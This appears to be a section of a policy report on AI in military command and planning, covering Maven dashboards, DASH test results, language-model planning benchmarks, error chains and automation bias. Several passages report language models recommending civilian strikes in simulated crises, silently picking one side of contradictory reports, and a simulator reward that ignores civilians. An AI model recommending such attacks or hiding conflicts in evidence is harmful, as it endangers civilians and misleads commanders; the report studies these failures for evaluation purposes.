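A scheduling program can make a plan that fits all its data but can't be carried out. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of a target that requires four JASSM-ERs, which are long-range cruise missiles. The software finds a squadron with two available pilots and two F-35s that can each carry two of the missiles. But pilots need a specific qualification to use this missile, and unless the database records whether these two have it, someone has to call the squadron and ask.

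The result depends on how the software treats a missing record. If it assumes that the pilots are qualified and they are not, the squadron may not discover the mistake until it receives its orders, about 12 hours before execution. The planners then have to find another crew, and may also have to move the tanker and escorts. If the software assumes that the pilots are not qualified, two usable aircraft may stay on the ground. It is safer to mark the qualification as unknown and have a planner call the squadron before the mission enters the schedule. Calling about two pilots takes much less time than asking every squadron about everyone.

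Small gaps add up because the cycle routinely handles hundreds of targets. Suppose a plan has 200 missions, and each has a 2 percent chance of a crew problem that the database doesn't show. If the problems are independent, the chance that no mission has one is 0.98 to the power of 200, or about 2 percent. On average, four missions will fail, and each may disrupt others that share its tanker or escort.

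The missing fact is in the squadron's files, so a better model would not help. Units tend to treat such records as local administration. A single upload would not be enough, because qualifications can lapse and pilots fall ill. The study lists similar last-minute questions from its authors' experience. In one, half of a ship's missile launch cells have stopped working, and planners need to know which versions of the Tomahawk cruise missile are in the other half.

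### Tools that units build themselves

Headquarters used to wait for a contractor to change their software. With MSS, staff can build some of their own displays and applications, and the Army now teaches soldiers to do it. In March 2026, its training staff were planning an eight-hour course for operators (Stenson, 2026, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*). By June, that course took six hours, and the Army also had a two-hour overview for senior leaders and a 40-hour course for builders, who learn to turn data into applications with little or no programming. A ten-day advanced course, still in development, will cover automated data feeds and custom ontologies.

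The 166th Regional Support Group in Puerto Rico shows how quickly a unit can start. Its commander said the unit had lacked immediate access to MSS. Instructors arrived at the start of June and trained 12 soldiers in about a week, finishing the day before an exercise began. They helped the soldiers design a dashboard with simulated data. They also copied the existing MSS products of the unit the 166th was due to replace, which put the 166th "months ahead of schedule", according to EIN Presswire's *MCCoE Maven Smart System training prepares 166th RSG for upcoming missions*. Micheal Clowser, who wrote the piece, leads the Army's MSS training plan and so is describing his own programme, but copying a working display clearly saves time.

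A unit that copies another unit's dashboard also copies its builders' choices about what to count. Suppose a unit has 40 trucks, of which six are broken, and only 28 drivers. The number of available trucks could be 40, 34 or 28, depending on whether the builders counted all trucks, working trucks or working trucks with drivers. If the new unit's commander assumes that every truck on the screen has a driver, the dashboard will be misleading even though its numbers are correct. The two dashboards may also come to differ, because a correction to the original does not necessarily reach the copy.

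At a week-long event run by the Air Force's 505th Command and Control Wing, analysts designed forecasting methods while cyber specialists built the displays, according to EIN Presswire's *Air Force Forges Decision Advantage through Logistics C2 Hackathon*. Separate teams worked on supply reports, demand forecasts and transport aircraft routing. Transcom likewise used professional data scientists and had operators supply the problems. A soldier fresh from a 40-hour course may understand the unit's problem better than these specialists, but is less likely to notice a statistical mistake. It would help if someone else tested each tool against a few days of known results before a commander used it.

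Someone must also look after the tool once it is in use. If another office renames a data field, a dashboard can lose track of the records and show zero broken trucks instead of an error. The 166th made one information systems officer responsible for its dashboard and operating picture. According to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026), the Marine Corps tells each command to name an MSS lead and identify the leads at the headquarters above and below it. Naming a person helps most if that person also has a list of the tools in use and the authority to switch off the ones nobody maintains.

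Even professional teams have to hand over their work. The U.S. Army's *CECOM ASIC civilian supports Soldiers through smarter tech solutions* describes how the Army Software Factory had to stop working on an app called MAPA by a fixed date, and another Army team took it over on what one of that team's members called a very aggressive timeline. MAPA now has about 86,000 active users. A dashboard that a sergeant builds for one headquarters is much less likely to have a second team ready to take it over, and the sergeant will probably move to another post within a few years.

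## How good are the recommendations, and how are they tested?

Staff can check a dashboard's count of trucks by counting the trucks themselves, but a recommended plan is harder to check because they carry out only one plan and never learn how the others would have gone. Testers therefore use substitutes, such as asking experts whether a plan would work or marking it against a list of things it should contain. These tests all give percentages, but a 97% from one and a 62% from another may measure almost entirely different things.

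The most widely quoted figures come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas. The first, in April 2025, tested small, separate programs.

### DASH-2: thousands of options

DASH-2, in July 2025, focused on one decision, choosing the best available weapon system for a target that staff had already identified. Six company teams and one military team watched crews make this decision without software, then built tools to help them. The Air Force then compared crews using the tools with crews working without them.

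The software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times more options than people alone, with accuracy "on par with human performance", according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem.

No commander can use 300 answers to one question, so a person or a program has to discard nearly all of them. According to the same official account, in one case a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. The higher figure is an estimate. At 70 percent, a tool that produced 6,000 solutions would produce 1,800 invalid ones.

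Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that ran the experiment, gave reporters different numbers. He said crews wrote three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the software wrote ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). By those numbers, the software was about 400 times faster per course of action but produced only about three times as many for each problem. Neither ratio matches the official figure of 30, and the Air Force has not explained how it calculated that figure.

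Claude also said that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan to use a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. The software left out a fact that an experienced planner would normally consider. It invented nothing, so this isn't really a hallucination, despite the headline. Such mistakes are harder to catch than absurd ones, because the plan looks sensible to anyone who doesn't know the weapon. Claude blamed the two-week timetable, which left too little time to build in checks.

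His account is consistent with the claim that software and people were equally accurate, since both could have been wrong quite often. The people in the next experiment were wrong quite often.

### DASH-3: 97 percent against 48

In September 2025, American, Canadian and British operators took part in DASH-3, which covered whole courses of action. The tools had to work out what support an attack needed, such as refuelling or jamming, and arrange all of it in order. The problems ranged from routine ones, like planning an airstrike, to obscure ones, like protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel.

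Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, written for the Air Force, reports that software took less than a minute to produce plans, while people took about 19 minutes. The best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid 97 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for people's plans.

The Air Force judged the plans itself, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. It has not said publicly what criteria it used, how many judges there were, whether they knew which plans came from software, or how many plans they marked. If the best tool passed on 29 plans out of 30, its true success rate could plausibly be from 83 to 99 percent. With 290 out of 300, the range would narrow to 94 to 98 percent.

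The comparison also sets the best tool against people in general. Picking the best tool after the test can make it look better than it is. If six tools were all truly right 90 percent of the time and each submitted 30 plans, there would be about a 70 percent chance that at least one scored 29 or 30 by luck. A fairer comparison would use the average tool or the best human crew, but the Air Force has released neither figure. Such luck can't explain all of a gap as wide as 97 to 48, but it could easily explain part of it.

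The conditions were hard on the human operators. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, told Breaking Defense that the organisers deliberately put operators under stress and outside their normal training. They had an hour for problems that involved space, cyber and naval forces, and had to use unclassified imitations of the networks they knew. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand. The best software retained their contents, which people forgot under pressure. But the company with the winning tool had first cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use, so the people who did that work deserve some of the credit for the 97 percent.

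DASH-3 was also a poor test of the mistake Claude had described, because a tool could score 97 percent and still choose an infrared weapon on a cloudy day. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* calls weather a key focus of the experiment, but Henley reports that the simulation could not fully include it, so organisers announced airfield closures and delays manually.

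The Air Force originally planned to measure how quickly and accurately a "human-machine team" made decisions, how many opportunities it missed and how confident the operator felt, according to its solicitation, reproduced by the government contract listing site BidNet Direct. The published figures instead compare software alone with people alone, which is less useful because a headquarters would use the two together. One operator, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave people a starting point, so a plan that counted as viable may still have needed work.

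DASH-3 is decent evidence that software with clean data can beat stressed people on unfamiliar problems, which are common in war. It doesn't show how software compares with experienced planners doing familiar work. Ohlund himself said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

### Language models on planning tests

The Air Force has not named the companies in DASH-3 or described their software in detail. Outside researchers have tested named language models, mostly on written scenarios.

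*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in 90 simulated crises, in which the models played countries and chose actions turn by turn. All three models chose civilian targets, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90, so an armed force's choice of model affects its legal risk. The average casualty value of the models' actions, Drinkall's score for expected civilian deaths, also rose as a crisis went on, from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

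Those models are now old. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, most of them newer, in *WARBENCH*, using 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a lawful recommendation at 92 percent of the points where the law limited its options, GPT-5.4 Pro at 88.5 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85 percent. This suggests progress, although the two studies set different tasks. Li and colleagues asked for only one decision per scenario, so their results don't show whether newer models still become more tolerant of harm over a long crisis.

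Small models that can run on a laptop did far worse, at 31 to 38.5 percent. Compressing them to save memory lowered their scores further, in one case from 31 percent to 7.5 percent. Units that lose their network connection may have only these small models to use.

Li and colleagues also tested the models on deliberately degraded information. When they removed 40 percent of the sentences in each scenario, Claude's score for tactical quality fell from 0.84 to 0.74 out of 1. When they replaced 40 percent of the tactical data with contradictory reports, it fell to 0.48. The models' answers tended to follow one version without mentioning the conflict. Headquarters receive contradictory reports every day, so this result is more worrying than the legal scores. Three of the nine tested models graded the answers, including their own, but they followed checklists written by military lawyers. In a sample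 of 27 scenarios, models grading this way agreed with human experts 85 to 93 percent of the time.

The most recent test, *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), gave twenty still newer models the first job in American joint planning, which is to read all the documents and define the problem before anyone proposes a solution. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and 1,257 pass-or-fail items for marking the results. The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, passed 62 percent of the items. Newer models usually beat older ones from the same family. For example, on a weighted scale where a perfect brief scores 1, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.485 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.370.

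The models included 58 percent of the required points that a document stated outright, but only 33 percent of those they had to infer. They listed constraints well but were poor at working out what the commander would need to know next. About 60 percent of the failures were omissions. In one crisis, the documents named seven partner governments, but a brief by Claude Opus 5 mentioned only "willing regional partners". The phrase is true, and a reader would probably not notice the omission, but the staff officer who has to telephone the embassies needs the names.

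Nobody knows whether 62 percent is a good score, because no human planners wrote briefs for comparison. A staff working under the same 3,000-word limit might score 65 or 95. The experts sometimes disagreed on the marking, and four of them split evenly on 26 of 190 items. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, which is building planning software for the Pentagon and so has some interest in showing that an ordinary model is not enough. But they have published the scenarios and the marked briefs, so others can check the work.

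### Trials with military staff

The Brazilian Air Force has tried models that run on a laptop with no internet connection, which suits staff who are not allowed to send classified material over outside networks. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) gave four image analysts ten multiple-choice questions based on a manual for identifying radars and other electronic equipment. Three of the analysts got all ten right and the fourth got eight. A system using the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen 2.5 also got eight and finished in 7.1 minutes, while the analysts averaged 26.5.

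The system matched only the lowest of the four human scores, which averaged 9.5, although the researchers describe this as matching the human score. It took 7.1 minutes only when it answered with a letter and no explanation. When it had to justify each answer, which an analyst would need to check it, the test took 20.3 minutes, longer than the fastest analyst's 15. Qwen 2.5 is an old model, and a current one of the same size would probably do better. The more important trial, in which analysts use the assistant to write a real report, had not yet taken place.

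Britain's Machine Speed Command and Control project, which ran from 2021 to 2024, tested people and software working together. *A challenging case for Artificial Intelligence*, by Turner, Leggatt and colleagues, describes tests of two assistants that used the 1943 invasion of Sicily as a test case. One listed groups with an interest in an issue and suggested how each might see it. The other proposed "decisive conditions", the changes a campaign has to bring about to succeed. The first assistant took 10 to 15 minutes to respond. It used Falcon 40B, a model already dated by the time of the test in January 2024.

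The team assessed usefulness instead of accuracy, arguing that plans at this level can be better or worse but not correct. That is reasonable, because even a strange suggestion can lead planners to a good idea. The planners found groups they had not thought of, and the suggestions made them question their own reasoning. But there were only two planners, both retired from such posts and both members of the research team, and they already knew the scenario. Their reactions show that the assistants could stimulate discussion. To test whether the plans improved, judges would have to compare plans made with and without the software, without knowing which was which.

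### Testing the model and testing the system

A benchmark usually gives the model everything it needs in one prompt, but in a headquarters other software controls what the model receives, and people decide what to do with the answer. A system can therefore work badly even if its model is good. The second British assistant was supposed to base its suggestions on the vulnerabilities of the campaign's "centre of gravity", which in this project meant the crux of the whole problem. The team had too little data on those vulnerabilities, and replacing the model would not have supplied it. The assistant therefore worked mainly from the campaign's final goal, and the planners found some of its suggestions weak and spent extra time working out where they had come from.

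Even a mediocre model may do well if fixed code does the arithmetic, the data are clean and a form rejects impossible values. The winning company in DASH-3 seems to have gained a lot from this kind of preparation.

Testing a system means running the whole path from the first report to the final order and breaking parts of it on purpose. Testers could let the ammunition feed go six hours out of date, hide a report the user isn't cleared to see, or enter the same howitzer twice. They would then check the final order and whether anyone noticed the problem. The test has to include staff, because they may correct a poor recommendation or approve it unread.

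A simulator can help with some of this. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a prototype at the US military academy at West Point that takes a squad leader's plan from the TAK map application and simulates it in a virtual village. So far it has moved a squad of about ten soldiers along a planned route. The simulated squad can't send scouts ahead or use drones, and a study with real leaders is still to come.

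The prototype is also meant to find its own plans by trial and error, and the quality of those plans depends as much on the scoring as on the simulator. The software earns 5 points for destroying the enemy squad and 0.45 for each enemy killed, and loses 0.50 for each of its own soldiers lost. If it kills all ten enemies and loses nine of its own ten soldiers, it still scores about 5 points, while staying put earns nothing. The list of rewards includes nothing about civilians. Software could pass every test of whether it maximises this score and still recommend attacks that no sensible commander would order.

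### Errors in a chain

Suppose a system finds an object, identifies it, calculates its position, picks a weapon and schedules the attack. If each step is right 95 percent of the time, the errors are independent and nobody checks the work, the chance that all five steps are right is 0.95 to the power of 5, or about 77 percent, so about 23 percent of plans would contain at least one mistake.

One check can change this a lot, depending on where in the process it comes. The table assumes that staff correct every mistake they catch and never reject anything correct.

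| Check | Plans with no mistake, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 77 |
| On the first step only, catching 90 percent of its mistakes | 81 |
| On the finished plan, catching half of the faulty plans | 89 |
| On the finished plan, catching 90 percent of the faulty plans | 98 |

Checking the finished plan works better because it can catch a mistake from any step, but it takes much more work. The person checking needs the image, the position calculation, the weapon data and the schedule, and will catch very little if they see only the finished order.

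Real errors often share a cause. If the calculated position is wrong, the weapon and the schedule may be wrong too. The errors then fall in the same few plans, so more than 77 plans in 100 can be free of mistakes. But those errors are harder to catch, because a check that relies on the same wrong position will show no inconsistency.

Errors accumulate over many steps, even when each step is usually done well. Ohlund's team divides producing an executable plan into 13 steps, one of which is writing courses of action. The best DASH-3 tool scored 97 percent on that step. If software did all 13 steps that well, only about 67 percent of unchecked plans would be correct at every step.

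The Air Force began testing chains of AI tools in May 2026. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that it linked three tools from different companies: one to identify objects, one to match them with weapons or other capabilities, and one to write courses of action. A captain said that his team used to finish one task in 50 minutes to an hour and could now finish five or six in that time. Ohlund said that the data was still being analyzed, and mentioned only faster decisions and more options. Judging the recommendations requires knowing the accuracy of the whole chain, which can't be worked out from the accuracy of each tool.

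Because the tools are interchangeable, the government can replace a weak one, but there are also more combinations to test. With three candidates for each of the three jobs, there are 27 possible chains, and a good result from one does not guarantee good results from the others.

### Testing after deployment

A system's test results can go out of date within months because the enemy changes its camouflage, a data feed changes its format, or the supplier replaces the model. Sometimes the users change the system themselves. When an analyst gives one of the Brazilian assistant's answers a thumbs-down and adds a comment, the comment becomes an instruction for later answers. In testing, one reviewer asked for numbered lists and soon got them, which did no harm. But an untested instruction to stop mentioning unlikely radar types would take effect just as quickly.

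Continuous testing means checking a random sample of outputs against the facts, including some that staff rejected and some areas where the system found nothing. Staff also need a fixed set of test cases to rerun after every change, and a record of which version produced each answer. The test cases should stay secret. The MA-Bench scenarios are published, so future models may well be trained on them, which would make their scores less meaningful. Someone also needs the authority to switch the system off when it falls below a set minimum standard, as soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises did with failing algorithms.

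Staff would have to check about 185 outputs to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 95 to 90 percent. At 20 checks a day, that would take more than nine days, during which the headquarters would still be using the system's answers. Rare errors are even harder to detect. Finding no mistakes in 300 checks would only make it unlikely that the error rate is above 1 percent.

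Little is publicly known about how much of this the Pentagon does. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes the latest DASH experiment, in which Air Force software measured each run as it happened and compared crews with and without the companies' tools. That is good practice, but the experiment took place in a laboratory, and the article gives no accuracy figures. The Pentagon has not published a running record of how accurate MSS is in operation. It should already have much of the data it would need for attacks, because MSS can store the damage assessments that analysts make afterwards, and staff could compare these with the system's original recommendations. Supply plans and intelligence summaries have no such routine follow-up, so a headquarters would have to assign someone to check afterwards whether they were right.

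## How do analysts and commanders treat outputs they did not produce?

People who act on a machine's output can trust it too much, which is called automation bias. They can also trust it too little and show algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject the output even when it is more accurate than the alternative. Cognitive offloading means handing mental work, such as remembering, comparing or keeping watch, to a machine. It is often sensible, as when an artillery officer uses a computer to calculate trajectories, but it becomes dangerous when the person also stops checking the result.

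Too much trust and too little have both killed people. In 2003, errors in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, also blame an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

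Automation bias causes two kinds of error: errors of commission, such as accepting a system's "launcher" label on a bus, and errors of omission, such as never looking at a real launcher because the system did not label it.

Integration could make users less likely to question a model's outputs. Someone who types a question into a chatbot has thought about the problem and may already expect a certain answer, whereas an AI-generated symbol on the common operating picture is there before the user has formed a view. The same map shows friendly units' self-reported GPS positions, which are usually right, and users may extend that trust to an AI detection drawn in the same style. Users have to click at least once to see the reasoning behind the detection, and the platform may not store it.

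Analysts tend to offload more of their checking to software as it becomes more convenient. Comparing eight systems by hand was slow, but it showed analysts when two systems disagreed. If software reconciles the sources first, analysts can miss the disagreement. Aversion to the software can also grow, because one absurd symbol may lead a user to distrust the whole display, including the parts that come straight from reliable reports. A sceptic who goes back to a private spreadsheet also stops correcting the shared record.

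Better models won't necessarily reduce automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied, probably because people check less when they rarely find anything wrong.

### The Military Academy experiment

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues invited 529 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to take a survey, and 236 completed it. The cadets used the wings and tail to judge whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained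 or still in testing, and randomised whether the advice was right.

The comparison group came from a 2022 survey in nine countries, in which members of the public did the same task. It consisted of the 702 respondents who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the plane to check the advice themselves.

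| Measure | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow the AI into a mistake, doing so in 3.9 percent of rounds compared with 9.0 percent. These figures understate how often people followed wrong advice, because they also count rounds in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, cadets followed it about one time in 12 and the public more than one time in six, after adjustment for age, sex and other differences.

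The experiment is decent evidence about automation bias but poor evidence about aversion. Both groups appear to have rejected good advice about 45 percent of the time, but these figures are probably much too high. The study counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer, so a cadet who was right from the start, received advice that agreed and kept the answer seems to count as having rejected it. The paper describes a filter to include only advice that contradicted the first answer, but the filter appears not to have been applied. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should have been about 524 rounds with AI advice, and the analysis includes 516, nearly all of them. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

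It is also unclear why the cadets did better. The researchers suggest that military education and training with AI helped, but say they can't prove it. In their statistical model, none of knowledge of AI, trust in AI or practice scores predicted who resisted wrong advice. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had made AI mistakes familiar, which may have contributed to the difference. The public group's practice score was also barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have little reason to prefer their own answer. The model adjusts for practice scores, but may not fully remove this difference.

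Cadets in an experiment by Kahn and colleagues changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, but the result is less reassuring than they suggest. They had randomised whether the advice was right, so the description was no guide to its accuracy in the experiment. The cadets responded to a claim about testing that they couldn't check, and an "approved" mark on a military display might affect them in the same way.

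The rates in a headquarters could well be higher. Every participant had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, while a Maven user often sees the box before making a judgment. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission. The cadets had only one simple task and nothing at stake except a few bonus points for finishing.

### Training and a little knowledge

In the 2022 survey, Horowitz and Kahn scored 9,000 adults on their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. People with the lowest scores had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after receiving AI advice. The chance peaked at 25 percent among people with modest scores and fell to 16 percent among those with the highest. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

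People could change their answers for better or worse, so the curve shows how much they relied on the advice, not how often it misled them. The top of the scale also includes only 25 people, those who answered both knowledge questions correctly. Still, the pattern suggests that short courses, such as the Army's two-hour Maven overview for senior leaders, could turn wary officers into overconfident ones. RealKM's *AI is changing the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (2025) describes a similar finding from a journal paper, that people with higher AI literacy were more likely to overestimate their own competence.

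Skill at the job seems to offer some protection. In the larger survey, people who did better in the practice rounds were slightly less likely to change their answers, and everyone changed them more often when the pictures were hard. This supports teaching analysts to read imagery as well as teaching them about AI.

The best evidence on training working analysts concerns a different task, telling real photographs from AI-generated ones. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026), 32 US government analysts each judged 40 images, took a 30-minute class on signs such as malformed hands and inconsistent shadows, and then judged 40 more. Half the group saw the two sets in the opposite order, so that an easier second set could not explain an improvement. Accuracy rose 9 percentage points from 72 percent, with a 95 percent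 confidence interval of 2.7 to 15.4 points.

Most of the gain came from analysts recognising real photographs as real. In earlier studies, similar classes had made people better at spotting fakes but more suspicious of genuine images, so this result suggests training can reduce undue suspicion as well as undue trust. But the second test came straight after the class, so nobody knows whether the improvement lasted a month. Judging whether an image is fake is also different from deciding whether to accept a model's advice about what the image shows.

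### What a flag means

Even an alert and well-trained analyst can misread a detection. Suppose a satellite image contains 10,000 objects, of which 200 are missile launchers. A detector finds 90 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 9,800 objects. This produces 180 correct flags and 490 false ones, so only 27 percent of the flags are right.

An object that this detector flags is probably not a launcher. Ordinary objects are so numerous that even a small error rate produces more false flags than there are launchers to find. A supplier could still truthfully advertise the detector as 95 percent accurate, since it classifies 9,490 of the 10,000 objects correctly. An officer who hears that figure, or hears that the detector finds nine launchers in ten, may wrongly assume that a flagged object is almost certainly a launcher.

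The share of correct flags depends heavily on where the detector is looking.

| Place | Launchers among 10,000 objects | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary countryside | 20 | 18 | 499 | 3% |
| The example above | 200 | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| A large missile base | 2,000 | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |

Analysts can therefore learn opposite habits from the same detector. Those reviewing images of the missile base learn to click "accept", and some of the 400 false flags get through. In images of the countryside, nearly every flag is wrong, so analysts who learn to expect this may dismiss the 18 correct ones. If the enemy moves its launchers out of the base when a war starts, the flags become much less reliable just after analysts have learned to trust them.

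Maven's vision models direct analysts to "abnormal or significant activity" in near real time, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. Abnormal activity is rare, so false alarms are likely to make up a large share of the alerts analysts see.

A second look helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first detector's. Such a sensor, with the same error rates, will confirm 162 of the launchers among the 670 flagged objects and about 25 of the false flags, so 87 percent of the confirmed flags will be right. But an inflatable decoy can fool both sensors. The second look also rejects 18 real launchers, on top of the 20 that the first detector missed.

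A better display could show how often recent flags of this type in this area were correct. The platform could calculate this from the analysts' corrections, provided they also check some unflagged objects. Telling analysts that 27 percent of similar flags were launchers would be much more useful than showing a confidence score of 0.91, which may mean only that the object closely resembles the launchers in the training images.

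Adding an explanation to each flag does not reliably help users judge when to trust it. *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of how people judge research summaries, notes that explanations can strengthen trust but have mixed effects on whether people rely on AI at the right times. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the most effective designs get users to question the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

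However, verifying the 670 flags at one minute each would take one person more than 11 hours. It would make sense to require checks on every flag where a mistake could kill someone and on a sample of the rest.

### What a score leaves out

Intelligence agencies already have rules for stating uncertainty. The American rules grew partly out of the failures before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to a research note from the National Intelligence University, the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004 Congress required reviews of whether intelligence reports properly express uncertainty.

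The current rules are in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, including their age, gaps and any chance of deception. They must separate what the sources contain from their own assumptions and judgements, and consider plausible alternatives. They must also explain why they are uncertain and, where appropriate, what new evidence would change their view.

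The directive gives probability terms fixed meanings. "Unlikely" means 20 to 45 percent, "likely" means 55 to 80 and "very likely" means 80 to 95. On that scale, an object flagged in the first example is unlikely to be a launcher, though a bright box gives a different impression.

Likelihood is separate from confidence, which reflects how good the evidence and reasoning are. An analyst can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. The same analyst might give a 50 percent chance that a closed bunker contains missiles, but with low confidence, because nobody has seen inside. To prevent confusion, the directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

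An analyst following these rules might write that the object is unlikely to be a launcher. A second sentence could state moderate confidence, based on one six-hour-old image of an area where the enemy uses decoys, and a third could add that support vehicles nearby would make a launcher more likely. A commander who sees only a score of 0.91 can't tell how old the image is, what else the object could be, or what to look for next.

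Summaries can lose the same information less visibly. Suppose ten reports mention an enemy river crossing, but eight of them repeat the same intercepted call, so there are only three independent sources. A language model might write in its summary that "multiple reports" describe a crossing, which is true but makes the evidence sound stronger than it is.

The rules may not apply to such outputs. The directive covers the analytic products of intelligence agencies, and a map symbol or a summary that an operations officer requests in MSS probably doesn't count as one. A companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires enough sourcing for readers to judge the quality and scope of the evidence and to retrieve the sources, but it applies only to types of product that the agencies designate. Information that goes straight from a model to a commander's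 screen may therefore be subject to fewer rules than an analyst's report.

Agencies are still working out how analysts should handle AI outputs. In December 2024, ODNI standardised how analysts cite public and commercial data, including AI-powered services, according to Federal News Network. By April 2026, the CIA had produced its first intelligence report written without human involvement, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). CIA analysts are still experimenting with how to evaluate, validate and cite AI-enabled insights, its deputy director said in The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It*. A legislative provision listed in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, calls for a briefing to Congress on whether two ODNI directives give analysts enough guidance on AI.

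The most visible remedy so far is the NGA's label "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), which it puts on products that no person has touched. The label also shows whether a machine interpreted the image, sent out the product or both, according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, the agency's director at the time, said commanders and the president needed to know this so that they could ask further questions.

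The agency has not published evidence on whether readers ask more questions. Horowitz and Kahn found that the effect of labeling a product as machine-made is hard to predict. When their survey described the adviser as well tested, people followed a human more often than an AI, but when it described the adviser as still in testing, they preferred the AI. Readers also cannot tell from the label how often the machine is right.

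Links to sources are more useful because a reader can follow them, but they can also give false reassurance. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers written by AI research agents, found that a number's appearance in a source is weak evidence that it came from there. For example, a summary might list 12 launchers and link to a report in which 12 is the number of trucks. The study also found that most of the numbers a strict checker could not verify were traceable, so staff who discard every unverified figure will lose a lot of good work.

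### How senior officials read AI-derived intelligence

Senior British officials were wary of AI-derived intelligence when researchers tested them. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study commissioned by GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, draws on conversations with 30 analysts and officials and an exercise with 16 senior officials. In the exercise, which concerned election security, the officials received assessments supposedly based on a machine-learning system.

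The officials questioned the AI's findings much more closely than they normally question intelligence. They were more willing to believe that AI could detect an event than that it could work out the cause. All were uncomfortable with results nobody could explain. They wanted confirmation from other sources before taking serious action, but were happy to use the AI's findings as a reason to investigate further.

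The officials were much more cautious than Manson's artillery targeter, who had come to approve targets by reflex. They knew that AI had produced the material and had seen little like it before. Researchers were also watching them, which Hughes and colleagues acknowledge may have changed their behaviour. The targeter was doing a routine job with a familiar tool. If familiarity explains the difference, the officials' caution will fade as AI-derived intelligence becomes normal. Hughes and colleagues expect demands for assurance to fall over time.

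The study also shows how information about uncertainty is lost before an assessment reaches a minister. Analysts should have several measures of a model's performance, such as its error rates and the origin of its training data. The proposal is to reduce these to two ratings, for accuracy and consistency, and then to a single rating of statistical confidence, which helps determine the wording of the final assessment. A single rating suits a minister with little time to read. But a model that is often wrong could receive the same middling rating as one that is usually right but fails badly in fog, and a minister using the assessment in foggy conditions would need to know which kind of model it relied on.

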